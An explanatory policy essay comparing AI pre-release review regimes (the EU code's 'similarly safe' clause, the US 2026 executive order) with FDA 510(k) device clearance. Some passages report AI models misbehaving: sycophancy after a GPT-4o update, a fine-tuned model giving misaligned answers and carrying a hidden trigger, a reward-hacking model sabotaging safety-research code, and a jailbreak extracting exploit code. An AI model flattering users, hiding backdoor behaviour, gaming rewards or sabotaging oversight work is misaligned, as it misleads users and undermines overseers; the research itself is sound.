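Google's card follows the logic of the European clause but does not cite it. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, cites the clause as one of three reasons for not updating a report after six months, but does not name any model to which the company has applied it. METR (2025) also included a section on similarly safe models in a template for companies writing frameworks. Developers have prepared to use the clause, but these documents do not show that any model has yet had a lighter review because of it.

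OpenAI's wording is slightly looser than the code's on a related exemption. Under the code, a developer can skip the six-monthly update if the model's capabilities, propensities and affordances (roughly, what it can do, what it tends to do, and what tools and access it has) have not changed. OpenAI's version requires only that capabilities have not "materially" changed. An update that changed what a model tends to do but not what it can do would meet OpenAI's condition but not the code's.

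A developer that used the clause would tell the AI Office in a report but would not have to publish a summary, so the public might never learn of it. The Commission has been able to enforce the rules since 2 August 2026. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, explains that the Office can now demand documents, run its own evaluations and ask for corrections, but still depends partly on the companies' definitions. The paper proposes a public classification of the choices behind a safety claim, such as what counts as a conclusive test. The definition of "similarly safe" would be a good candidate for inclusion.

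Google took an even broader shortcut in April 2025, when a spokesperson told Fortune that the company would publish its fuller safety report "once per model family". An AI governance expert objected that a version adapted for coding or cybersecurity can behave very differently from the model it came from. A year later Google's safety framework introduced "material capability change assessments", which *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes as a way to decide whether a new version has gained meaningful abilities. This is better than relying on the family name, but the company still makes the decision.

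### Medical devices since 1976

Before 1976, an American company could sell most medical devices without showing the FDA that they worked. Congress changed this after the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device, injured thousands of women. The new law sorted devices into three classes by risk and required premarket approval for the riskiest, such as heart valves, usually with evidence from clinical trials.

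Thousands of devices were already on sale, however, and requiring trials only for new ones would have protected existing products from competition. Congress therefore let a company sell a new device if it notified the FDA 90 days in advance, under section 510(k) of the statute, and the agency found the device "substantially equivalent" to one already on the market. The older device, called the predicate, must have the same intended use. The technology may differ if the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate and raises no different questions about safety or effectiveness. The FDA then "clears" the device, which is a weaker finding than approval.

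In *Medtronic v. Lohr*, a 1996 case about a pacemaker, the Supreme Court noted that the FDA spent an average of 20 hours on a 510(k) review, compared with 1,200 on a premarket approval. The Court also observed that the shorter review assessed equivalence, not safety. A dangerous device could therefore pass if its predicate was equally dangerous.

A cleared device can become a predicate, even for a competitor's product. The European clause is stricter, because few companies know enough about a rival's model to use it as a reference. But both systems accept products that predate them. The devices on sale in 1976 had never had an FDA review, and a model released before July 2025 can serve as a reference without an assessment under the code. The code does at least exclude a model if there is good reason to think it unsafe.

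### The ancestry of a metal hip

DePuy, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson, sold an artificial hip called the ASR XL in which a metal ball moved inside a metal cup. Surgeons in the United States began implanting it in 2005. The parts shed metal particles as they rubbed together, which damaged the surrounding tissue in some patients. DePuy recalled the hip in August 2010, along with a related implant sold only outside the United States. About 93,000 people worldwide had received one of the two. British registry data suggested that about 13% of patients with the ASR XL needed another operation within five years.

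DePuy did not have to test its ASR XL metal-on-metal hip in a clinical trial before selling it. In a 2013 New England Journal of Medicine article, *The 510(k) Ancestry of a Metal-on-Metal Hip*, Brent Ardaugh, Stephen Graves and Rita Redberg traced the hip's predicates, and their predicates in turn. They found a family tree of 95 devices going back more than five decades. It included metal-on-metal hips from before 1976, some of which surgeons had abandoned because too many had to be replaced.

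The device sold abroad used the same kind of cup but preserved more of the patient's own bone. It never got the premarket approval it would have needed in the United States, but the cup reached American patients as part of a total hip replacement that qualified for the 510(k) route. Congress had expected the FDA to move old high-risk devices out of that route eventually, but the agency did not require approval applications for metal-on-metal total hips until 2016.

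A predicate's failure does not automatically affect devices cleared by comparison with it. A company can generally cite a device as a predicate even if its maker has voluntarily recalled it. Boston Scientific withdrew its ProteGen sling, a mesh for treating incontinence, in 1999, but other companies had already used it as a predicate, and their products became predicates in turn. In 2023 Kushal Kadakia and colleagues examined 510(k) devices that had the most serious type of recall between 2017 and 2021. Among those whose predicates they could trace, 44% had a predicate with the same type of recall. Devices with a recalled predicate were about six times as likely as others to have such a recall.

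### Recalls and the verdict of 2011

In *Medical Device Recalls and the FDA Approval Process* (2011), Diana Zuckerman, Paul Brown and Steven Nissen counted device recalls by review route. They found 113 recalls from 2005 to 2009 of devices that the FDA considered capable of causing serious harm or death.

| Route to market | Serious recalls | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 510(k) clearance | 80 | 71% |
| Premarket approval | 21 | 19% |
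| Exempt from review | 8 | 7% |
| Other | 4 | 4% |

The study's 71% figure is evidence that most of the devices with life-threatening faults had reached patients without the clinical testing that premarket approval involves. It is weaker evidence that the 510(k) route is more dangerous, though people sometimes quote it as proof, because far more devices use that route. GAO counted about 12,200 clearances and about 170 original premarket approvals between 2003 and 2007. By that measure, 510(k) devices made up almost 99% of new products and accounted for 71% of the serious recalls. A device with premarket approval was therefore more likely to have a serious recall, which is unsurprising because premarket approval is meant for the riskiest devices.

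The FDA asked the Institute of Medicine, an independent body that advises the government, to review the 510(k) route. The institute's committee reported in July 2011 that the route was not a reliable screen for safety and effectiveness and could not be turned into one, because the law required only that a device resemble an earlier one. The committee recommended replacing it with a new system that would combine review before sale with better monitoring afterwards. It also said it had found no public health crisis and was not suggesting that the devices already on sale were unsafe.

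The FDA kept the route, but in 2018 it proposed encouraging companies to use newer predicates after finding that nearly a fifth of clearances relied on a predicate more than ten years old. A newer predicate makes the comparison more relevant to current medicine, but it may still be many clearances removed from the last device that anyone tested in patients.

### Medical devices that use AI

The FDA has authorised more than 1,000 devices that use AI, nearly all through the 510(k) route. Most analyse medical images. Urs Muehlematter and colleagues (2023) traced the predicates of AI devices cleared between 2019 and 2021 and found that more than a third had an immediate predicate with no AI. In radiology, the task often changed along the chain of predicates. A program that flags a suspected stroke fails in different ways from one that measures a blood vessel, even if both process the same scan.

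Branden Lee and colleagues (2025) looked at 950 AI devices authorised by late 2024 and found 182 recalls affecting 60 of them. They found that only a few recalls might have involved the AI itself. About 43% of the 182 recalls came within a year of authorisation, and recalls were more common among devices without reported clinical validation. Many recalls are for faults that a software update can fix, so the count is a poor measure of how many patients were harmed. But testing before sale might have caught the faults that appeared within a year.

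### How small steps add up

The hip's family tree is an example of drift. If reviewers compare each version only with the one before, every step can be small and the total change large. Suppose a developer may skip full review for any update that scores no more than 10% above its predecessor, and makes ten updates that each score 5% higher than the last:

1.05<sup>10</sup> = 1.63

The tenth update scores 63% above the original, although none of the ten came close to the limit.

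| Update | Above the previous version | Above the original |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 5% | 10.3% |
| 5 | 5% | 28% |
| 10 | 5% | 63% |

The remedy is to compare each model with the last one that had a full assessment, as Anthropic's earlier policy did. The second update would then exceed the limit and need full review. Congress adopted a similar rule in 2022 for devices whose makers agree with the FDA in advance on a plan for future changes. The maker can then make those changes without a new application, but only the version that the FDA originally reviewed can serve as a predicate.

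The European code makes a long chain difficult but may not rule it out. A reference model released since July 2025 must have completed the full assessment. Under the code, that assessment includes the outside testing that a similar model can skip, so a model that skipped it apparently cannot be the reference for the next one. But the appendix does not say so explicitly, and a developer could argue that its model had completed everything the code required of it. Developers could then disregard "minor increases" afresh at each step. The AI Office could resolve this with a sentence of guidance.

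### Whether a small change means a small risk

Even one small step can matter if success depends on getting many things right in a row. Suppose a model has a 90% chance of completing each stage of a ten-stage cyberattack. It completes the whole attack 35% of the time. If an update raises its reliability at each stage by 5%, to 94.5%, it completes the whole attack 57% of the time. The increase is again 63%, because the same factor of 1.05 compounds ten times. A benchmark that tests the stages separately would show a modest improvement.

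Other changes alter a model's behaviour without raising its scores. On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The company expected a subtle change and did not announce it in advance. Users soon noticed that the model flattered them, endorsed poor decisions and encouraged their anger or doubts. OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April.

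On 2 May, OpenAI explained what had gone wrong. Some expert testers had said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company released the update because it had done well on standard evaluations and users in small trials had seemed to like it. OpenAI later called this the wrong decision. None of the tests it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy, the tendency to tell people what they want to hear. One likely cause of the sycophancy was a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People tend to reward agreement, and the new signal seems to have weakened the one that had kept flattery in check.

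OpenAI said it would treat behavioural problems, such as deception or unreliability, as reasons to block a release, even when the measurements looked good. It concluded that no launch was small, and it planned to let some users try updates early, give more weight to testers' impressions and announce even subtle changes.

The update would have done well in a comparison like the European one, because it was about as capable as its predecessor and OpenAI knew of no important difference between them. Flattery is very different from the four risks in the code, and the company reversed the update within days. But the evidence of trouble came from the impressions of people who had spent time with the model, which are the easiest kind of evidence to leave out of a quick comparison.

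A small amount of training can cause a more dangerous change in behaviour. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Jan Betley, Owain Evans and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of answering coding requests with insecure code without warning the user. They then asked it questions unrelated to programming. On a selected set of eight, it gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time, such as arguing that AI should enslave humans or giving harmful advice. The original model gave no misaligned answers to those eight questions. On a wider set of questions chosen in advance, the trained model's rate was about 6%.

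The researchers ran controls to find out what caused the change. A model trained on secure code stayed normal. So did one trained on the same insecure code when the user had asked for it for a computer security class, so the apparent intention behind the code mattered more than the code itself. Another model wrote insecure code only when a particular marker appeared in the request. Without the marker it behaved normally, and a tester who did not know the marker would have found nothing wrong. With the marker, it gave misaligned answers about half the time.

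Later research found the same effect in other models and with other kinds of data. Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues produced it by training models on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous suggestions about extreme sports. Some of their models gave misaligned answers up to 40% of the time, and the effect appeared even in a model with half a billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. OpenAI researchers traced the effect partly to a pattern of internal activity associated with villainous characters, and found that training on a few hundred examples of good behaviour could largely reverse it.

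Developers do not normally train their products on deliberately bad advice, which limits what these experiments imply about ordinary updates. Anthropic's *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025) is closer to practice. The researchers first gave a model documents describing ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it on some of the tasks that Anthropic uses for its real models. When the model learned to cheat, it also became more deceptive in other ways, and in 12% of trials it tried to sabotage code meant for safety research. Ordinary safety training made it behave well in conversation but left much of the bad behaviour in longer tasks, which a short chat-based test would have missed. The researchers also found a simple fix. They told the model during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, so it did not learn to associate cheating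 with wider misconduct.

None of this training is likely to raise a model's scores for dangerous knowledge, so the European benchmark condition would not catch it. The condition about known differences might, because a developer now has reason to suspect that narrow training can have broad effects. But the code covers only differences the developer knows about, and the developer would have to look for these effects to find them.

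Benchmarks are better at detecting changes in general ability. If a new version kept its family name but scored far above its predecessor on a broad index of ability, a company that tested once per family could treat the two as one model. Under the European clause, the two would probably count as different models, provided that the gain also appeared on the benchmarks relevant to each risk. A large jump on a broad index is a good reason to run tests for danger, which the index itself does not measure.

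### The case for the clause

Repeating every test on weaker versions of the same model would waste scarce expertise. Under the code, at least 20 working days is appropriate for most evaluations. If a developer releases a model in three sizes, outside testers need twelve evaluations of about that length to examine each size for all four named risks, but only four to examine the largest. The other eight would take about 160 working days, mostly to confirm that a weaker model cannot do what a stronger one could not. The testers could use that time to evaluate a new model or run a more realistic test of the largest one.

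As with GPT-4.1, this argument works better for dangers that grow with ability than for a model's behaviour. It also depends on the large model having passed because it lacked dangerous abilities. If the large model passed only because its safeguards were good, the developer has to check that the smaller model's safeguards are just as good.

The device record also offers some support for an expedited lane. The 510(k) route has brought tens of thousands of products to market, and most never had a serious recall. The Institute of Medicine rejected the route's logic but found no crisis. Requiring a clinical trial for every new size of catheter would delay useful improvements and protect few patients. The hip was different because its predicates supplied precedents for its parts but no evidence of how the finished product would wear inside a patient.

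The European clause avoids several of the older route's faults. It requires a comparison for each risk, makes it hard to use a competitor's product as the reference, and sets a deadline for acting when a reference fails. It would be safer if developers had to compare every new version with one that outsiders had tested and publish the name of the reference model. Neither change would require extra tests of a weaker model if outsiders had already tested a larger model in the same family.

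## The US review of unreleased AI models, 2026

In 2026 the US government began examining some AI models before release. The review is voluntary, and the order that created it gives officials no power to stop a release, whereas the FDA can reject a drug. Yet within a month of the order, the government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models and persuaded OpenAI to hold back three more.

### How the order came about

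The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, was already testing unreleased models that developers chose to share. Anthropic and OpenAI had shared theirs since 2024, and many other leading developers joined them in May 2026, according to the James Madison Institute, a free-market think tank in Florida. The institute wanted sharing to remain voluntary and warned that a formal checkpoint would become a political tool. It favoured a suggestion that companies give CAISI any model with materially new abilities a few weeks before release.

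In April, Anthropic alarmed officials by announcing Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Center for American Progress, in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, traces the executive order on testing to that announcement. Officials then argued for weeks about how restrictive and how mandatory the testing should be. They called off a signing ceremony after technology leaders had gathered at the White House, according to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*. President Trump signed a revised order without a ceremony on 2 June.

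The main change was a shorter review. A May draft gave the government access to a model for up to 90 days, and some people in the industry wanted 14. The signed order allows up to 30, according to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026). The revision also added the Commerce Secretary, whose department includes CAISI, to the officials the agencies must consult.

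### Section 3 of the order

Section 3 of Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), gave agencies 60 days to produce a voluntary procedure and a classified benchmark of a model's "advanced cyber capabilities". The work is shared by the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA), which gathers electronic intelligence, and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps defend civilian networks. A model that reaches a certain threshold on the benchmark is a "covered frontier model".

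The NSA's director sets the threshold after consulting other officials. The wording is less clear about who decides whether a particular model meets it, but the Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) interprets this as the director's job too. The federation objects that the same official would then set the threshold and judge models against it, with no outside expert to catch mistakes.

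A developer that takes part first asks the government whether a model it is building is covered. If it is, the developer gives officials access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners". The developer and the government choose those partners together, to help operators of critical infrastructure strengthen their defences before attackers can use the model. The 30 days end when the partners get the model, so the public may wait longer.

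The order doesn't specify what result a model must achieve or what officials may do if they find a serious danger. It also states that nothing in section 3 authorises a mandatory licence or permit for releasing a model. That sentence limits only section 3, not the government's other powers, including the export controls the Commerce Department used ten days later.

### Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June. They are the same underlying model, but Fable 5 went on general release with strong safeguards against misuse, while Mythos 5, with fewer safeguards, went to a small group of organisations for defensive work. Before launch, Anthropic invited the US government, Britain's AI Security Institute and several private organisations to attack Fable 5's safeguards. They and Anthropic's staff spent thousands of hours testing them, according to Anthropic's *Statement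 on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

At 5:21 pm on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a directive that barred all foreign nationals, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from using either model. The company had no reliable way to check nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone. The letter gave no details of the government's concern.

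The directive was based on a report by Amazon researchers. They had bypassed Fable's safeguards with prompts that led it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit the flaw. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that when the company gave the same tasks to weaker models, several found the same vulnerabilities. Every model tested could write the exploit, including the small Claude Haiku 4.5 and Kimi K2.7, from the Chinese company Moonshot.

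If Anthropic is right, the government withdrew a model over something that models still on sale could do, which is overtriage on a very large scale. Anthropic had an obvious interest in that conclusion, but it was right to ask how much the bypass gave an attacker beyond what was already available. The company has since begun drafting a scale for such bypasses, known as jailbreaks, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others. The draft scores jailbreaks on how much ability they add, how many kinds of attack they help with, how easily someone could turn them into a real attack and how easy they are to discover. In June, officials had no agreed scale for judging when a jailbreak was serious enough to act on.

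Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and reports that it blocks Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time. The classifier also blocks harmless coding requests more often than before. CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, by Anthropic's account, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". The government restored access to Mythos 5 for some American organisations on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June. Fable 5 returned the next day. Anthropic also promised officials earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to work alongside the government's testers, and computing power for the tests.

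### GPT-5.6

OpenAI had been showing GPT-5.6 to officials for about a month when two White House offices asked it to limit the release. Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (25 June 2026) calls this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. A source told Axios that the reason was the model's "Mythos-like" capability. The decision on Fable 5 had instead rested on a specific weakness in that model's safeguards.

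On 26 June OpenAI gave about 20 government-approved companies access to GPT-5.6. The limit applied to all three versions: the powerful Sol, the mid-range Terra, and Luna, which OpenAI built for speed and low cost. Luna might have been released sooner if the review had sorted models by danger. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) reports OpenAI's view that even Sol was better at finding and fixing vulnerabilities than at carrying out whole attacks, and that it fell short of the "critical" level in the company's safety framework.

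CAISI then ran more tests, and OpenAI kept technical experts in Washington to answer questions. On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI the "green light", and the company released all three versions on 9 July. A White House official rejected the phrase, saying that "no such permission is required or granted". The official described the order correctly, but OpenAI had just seen Anthropic lose two models for more than two weeks and had good reason not to risk refusing.

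The Center for American Progress argues from this sequence that the review is voluntary in name only and amounts to licensing that no law authorizes. It concedes that the action against Mythos may have been legitimate and that another administration might have done the same. It worries mainly that a government with a record of punishing opponents could use the same power against a company it dislikes.

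### Speed by negotiation

GPT-5.6 went from limited preview to public release in 13 days, and customers were without Fable 5 for 19 days. Both periods are shorter than the 30 days in the order, but neither model went through an expedited lane. Such a lane has criteria known beforehand, so that a drug company, for example, can check whether its drug qualifies for priority review. Nobody has published a criterion that entitled GPT-5.6 or Fable 5 to a quick decision, and the order does not provide a shorter review for models that resemble earlier ones or carry less risk.

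The two companies got their decisions through negotiation. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told CNBC that he had a "collaborative back and forth" with the Commerce and Treasury secretaries, according to Fortune (2026). Anthropic could train and test a new classifier within two weeks. A start-up with 30 employees probably could not negotiate with cabinet secretaries or produce a classifier that quickly, so the same review might take it much longer, even if its model were safer.

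Negotiation let officials concentrate on the weakness that worried them, and a developer could fix it without starting a new application. But the next developer could learn little from the outcome about what the government would accept. By contrast, after the FDA approved eteplirsen on the basis of a small rise in dystrophin, other companies knew roughly how large a rise they needed. Altman said that OpenAI had made many changes during the talks, but a competitor could not tell which of them had satisfied the government. OpenAI said that this kind of process should not become the long-term default, and Anthropic wanted Congress to put a transparent process into law.

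### The August framework

The agencies finished the voluntary procedure on time. On 4 August officials previewed it for companies including Google, Anthropic and OpenAI, and said they would not publish it. They didn't let anyone scan or photograph the document, so the companies have had to rely largely on memory. Most of what the public knows comes from people who attended the meetings or heard about them afterwards.

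According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers models that are closed, meaning the developer doesn't release the weights, and that have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose national security risks. It doesn't clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". In September a source told Axios that the government was in effect telling companies they would know a new frontier model when they were making one. The classified threshold may be far more precise, but only the government and the people it tells can know whether it is.

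During the review, the model must stay in a high-security environment with detailed logs of who uses it. Several officials take part rather than a single office, and they encouraged companies to submit models as close to their final form as possible. Submitting late makes sense if the safeguards need testing, as with Fable 5, because an early version may not have them yet. But it leaves little time to fix a serious fault, and it would not prevent an incident during testing like the Hugging Face hack. The final framework also has no process for telling the public about such incidents.

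A month later, on 3 September, OpenAI began to release GPT-6 Astra, the first model that seemed an obvious fit for the review. It was also the first model OpenAI had rated "critical" for cyber ability. Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026) reports that the company had already slowed the release to add safety tests. A limited set of organisations got the model first, with paying customers due to follow within days. The order describes the same sequence, with partners first and the public later, though OpenAI's own safety framework could also have produced it.

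### Open models

The framework excludes open models, whose weights anyone can download, and states that nothing in it should be read as restricting them after release. In one respect, open models need a check before release more than closed ones do, because no later check can keep them from people who would misuse them. Anthropic could switch off Fable 5 on the day the directive arrived, but no one can recall an open model once thousands of people have copied it.

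Many of the strongest open models come from China, which complicates the government's review. In *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), Joseph Hoefer, an AI specialist at the lobbying firm Monument Advocacy, told Axios that the framework was never going to be the right tool for Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen. Companies take part to stay on good terms with the US government, which Chinese developers have little reason to do. If only American developers of open models had to wait, users could download a Chinese model in the meantime.

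The review excludes open models, but they can still be hazardous. In Anthropic's tests, the open model Kimi K2.7 could reproduce the exploit that had led officials to act against Fable 5, and its developer, Moonshot, has no part in the review. Mitchell (2026) reports in *SCOOP* that officials told companies on 4 August that they were considering whether to include open models.

Not all developers of open models have welcomed the exemption, which spares them the wait for review but also denies them any benefit from having passed. Some, along with smaller companies, told Fortune that customers might come to prefer closed models because those looked "government-approved".

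### Dangers other than hacking

The order's screening criterion covers only cyber ability. Suppose a new model could guide a novice through making a dangerous virus but was mediocre at breaking into computers. It would fall below the threshold, and the order provides no other way for it to become a covered model. The developer could release it without any federal official having seen it, though the developer might test it under its own safety policy or offer it to CAISI, and some state laws might require a published assessment.

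A threshold based on hacking ability may not often miss dangerous general-purpose models. A general-purpose model's abilities tend to improve together, so the threshold would probably catch most of the models that are strongest in biology. The order doesn't restrict what officials may test a covered model for. The criterion is more likely to miss a specialised biology model, or one that is dangerous because of how it behaves, since a model can deceive its users or resist correction without being especially good at hacking.

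The government does study some of these hazards. In October, Scale AI published DualChem, a benchmark it developed with CAISI for judging the risks of models in chemistry, according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026). But a high score on DualChem would not make a model "covered" under the order.

The August framework may be broader, because a model that helps people make biological weapons is a national security risk. Anthropic's promise of early access is also broader, because it covers any model that materially advances the frontier in areas relevant to national security. If officials read the framework this way, they are using a criterion that is not in the order, and the developer of a biology model cannot tell from any public text whether to submit it for review.

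### Thirty days and the pace of releases

Early in 2026 the median gap between major model releases was 49 days. Google moved much faster in the autumn and released four models in the seven weeks to 18 November. The number of reviews under way at once equals the rate of releases multiplied by the length of each review. At Google's pace, with a 30-day review of every model, that would be:

(4 ÷ 49) × 30 = 2.4

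| Length of review | Share of a 49-day gap | Google models under review at once |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days (some companies' request) | 29% | 1.1 |
| 30 days (signed order) | 61% | 2.4 |
| 90 days (May draft) | 184% | 7.3 |

With a 90-day review, a typical developer would have had its next model ready before officials finished reviewing the last one. A 30-day review fits between two typical releases. It delays each model by up to a month but need not reduce the number a company releases, because the company can work on the next model while it waits. The table assumes that every model is covered and every review takes the full time allowed, so the real load should be lighter.

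Thirty days is still tight for the testers because it includes only about 21 working days, and Europe's code of practice gives 20 as the minimum for most evaluations. The government could therefore do one round of testing, but would have almost no time to repeat it after the developer fixed a problem. The 14 days that some companies wanted would have allowed only half a round.

Several developers may also submit models in the same month, which CAISI is poorly equipped to handle. *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* (2026), an Associated Press story carried by ABC News, describes it as a "tiny" division that has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. The NSA is much larger, but the order provided no new money for the work. A commentary in Federal News Network, *AI safety depends on government capacity. Washington is weakening it* (2026), calls on the government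 to start rebuilding its expertise now.

Developers have filled part of the gap with their own experts and computing power. That makes the tests faster and probably better, because the people who built a model know it best. It also makes officials depend on the company they are reviewing. The FDA has a similar problem with the fees that pay most of its reviewers' salaries, but Congress sets the rules for those fees, while Anthropic decides how much help to offer.

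### The arguments over secrecy and scope

When Trump signed the order, the White House defended its narrow scope, saying that the government was not overseeing all new models because such overreach would have "chilling effects" on speech and innovation. Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute told PBS News that the order was an imperfect step in the right direction. He liked that it was voluntary but worried that it was vague about how models would be chosen.

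The government has good reasons to keep the benchmark secret. A developer that knew the questions could train a model to do badly on them, and detailed questions about hacking might help attackers. These reasons are much weaker for the framework, which sets out a procedure. The order classifies the benchmark but doesn't say the framework should be secret.

On 9 September, 28 organisations wrote to Trump to ask for the framework's release. *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (Americans for Responsible Innovation, the Center for Democracy and Technology and others, 2026) accepted that the government might have to withhold some parts, but asked it to publish the review's standards, requirements and structure. The letter argued that showing the document only to the largest companies could entrench their models, and that Congress needed to see it before writing its own rules.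 The signatories ranged from the Center for American Progress on the left to Americans for Prosperity on the right.

Secrecy may also make the review less effective. Semafor reported in August that companies worried firms left out of the briefings would know too little about the review to volunteer. The Federation of American Scientists points out that no public criteria exist for choosing trusted partners, so a hospital or power company cannot tell whether it qualifies. Conner (2026) notes in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI* that it is also unclear whether developers may share a covered model with foreign governments. If they may not, they could lose testers as experienced as the British institute that examined Fable 5.

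In August, the non-profit Protect Democracy requested the framework, the names of the companies taking part and the legal basis for the review. It sued four government bodies on 1 September. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) sets out the organisation's complaint that officials are choosing which products companies can sell, and to whom, without oversight from Congress or the public.

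The government answered on 30 October that it would withhold all 30 records it had found, 60 pages in total. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) goes through the list. The framework is seven pages long and dated 31 July. The government said that disclosing the classified material could cause "grave damage to national security", and that other records contained confidential business information or legal advice. The only legal basis it cited for the review was a draft executive order from May, which it also withheld.

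The list of withheld records included 28 messages to AI companies, nearly all of them emails, that named trusted partners cleared to use a covered model before its release. The earliest dates from 25 June, the day before OpenAI opened GPT-5.6 to its 20 or so approved companies. The government was therefore treating at least one model as covered more than a month before it finished the framework for covered models.

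### The position in December 2026

CAISI is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. It is supposed to be an independent division of the Commerce Department, but its officials were recently asked to report informally to a White House office, according to PBS News' *AP sources* (2026). The people who test a model may therefore answer to those who negotiate its release. FDA reviewers of the voucher drugs complained of much the same arrangement.

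The administration has also reached a separate, non-binding accord with the frontier developers. On 3 December the heads of its AI task force and company leaders agreed on deadlines for four of the accord's main goals, according to Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026), which quotes Semafor. One goal is for companies to hire external safety auditors by the end of the month. Auditors could do some of the testing that CAISSI lacks the staff for, but each company would choose its own auditor.

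## How to sort frontier models for review: the proposals of 2026

The US government had no public criteria for choosing which unreleased models to review. Several people proposed criteria in the second half of 2026. Their proposals differ in who sorts the models, how early the review comes, and what happens to a model that should not have passed.

### Vetting by law

The simplest design gives every frontier model a full review. *Check Before Launch* (Sexton, 2026), a memo for the Washington think tank Third Way, proposes that an independent reviewer decide whether each model is safe before the American public can use it. A model that failed could not be released. Training volume and ability would determine which models count as frontier, but the memo gives no figure for either.

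The reviewer could be CAISI, the government's testing centre, or a private auditor licensed by the government. Sexton sees faults in both. CAISI could easily consult classified information, but government agencies can be slow and the White House could interfere. Private auditors would be further from politicians, but the developers would pay them and might come to expect approval. Either way, Sexton wants CAISI's budget to rise from $15 million a year to at least $100 million.

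US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced a different plan in July, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026). It covers companies that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations and sorts them by size.

| Developer | Revenue over three years | AI spending over three years | Main duty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Any | Any | Publish a report with each new or substantially modified model |
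| Large | Over $50 million | At least $1 billion | Publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit of whether the company follows it |
| Very large | Over $5 billion | At least $10 billion | Hire a licensed verifier to judge whether its precautions are adequate |

Only the very large developers need an outside verifier's opinion on whether their precautions are good enough. The standard resembles the FDA's for drugs in that a model's expected benefits must outweigh its risk of catastrophe. The verifier must report at least every six months. A company that releases a model every 49 days, the median gap in early 2026, could release three models between reports.

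The bill does more to correct mistakes than to prevent them. A verifier that learns an earlier favourable finding no longer holds must say so within seven days. If it finds an imminent risk of catastrophe, it has 72 hours to tell the Secretary of Commerce, who can suspend the model for up to 45 days and then for renewable periods of 90 days. The verifier can lose its licence, but people harmed by a model it wrongly cleared could sue it only for wilful misconduct. Sexton objects that the bill doesn't require any verifier or official to decide before release whether to block a model.

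The bill lets a new Under Secretary of Commerce raise the computing threshold, after considering advances in algorithms and other factors, but not lower it. This would make the sorting worse every year, because better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The Secretary could not use an emergency order against a dangerous model below the threshold. Replacing "increase" with "change" would fix the clause.

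Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published his own outline, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), on 30 November. He asks for laws on risk assessment, testing and auditing, evaluators who work inside the companies, a speed limit on AI that improves itself, and the general pace of development. In a passage quoted in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he also says that federal law should mainly be a floor that states can exceed. The FRONTIER Act would instead stop states from adding their own duties on transparency, audits and incident reports, so states could not cover the models that its threshold misses.

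### A fixed wait

A waiting period requires less judgment about how dangerous a model is. In *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing*, Anna Wang (2026) proposes that a company be allowed to use a new model only for safety testing for a set number of days. The count starts when the company sends an auditor a hash of the model's weights, a short fingerprint that would reveal whether the model was later swapped. Legislators might begin with 10 days and move towards 90, because some problems take time to appear, such as those that arise in long tasks or among many models working together.

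Some sorting is still needed, because the wait applies to a family of models only once any version is substantially more capable than the last model to complete a wait. Models below a minimum level of ability are exempt, so that harmless ones don't have to wait. The developer makes the first judgment and is penalized if it wrongly claims that a model is not covered. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early, for instance to counter a model that is already doing damage. Training can continue during the wait. Wang feared that blocking it would lead companies to submit fewer versions for testing.

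Amodei suggests that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model for their own AI research, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait. In *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, Gould and Bostock (2026) tested 60-day and 14-day waits in a forecasting model built by the AI Futures Project. In that model, the 60-day wait delayed superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, by 126 days, and the 14-day wait delayed it by 37. The effect is small because during the wait researchers keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse.

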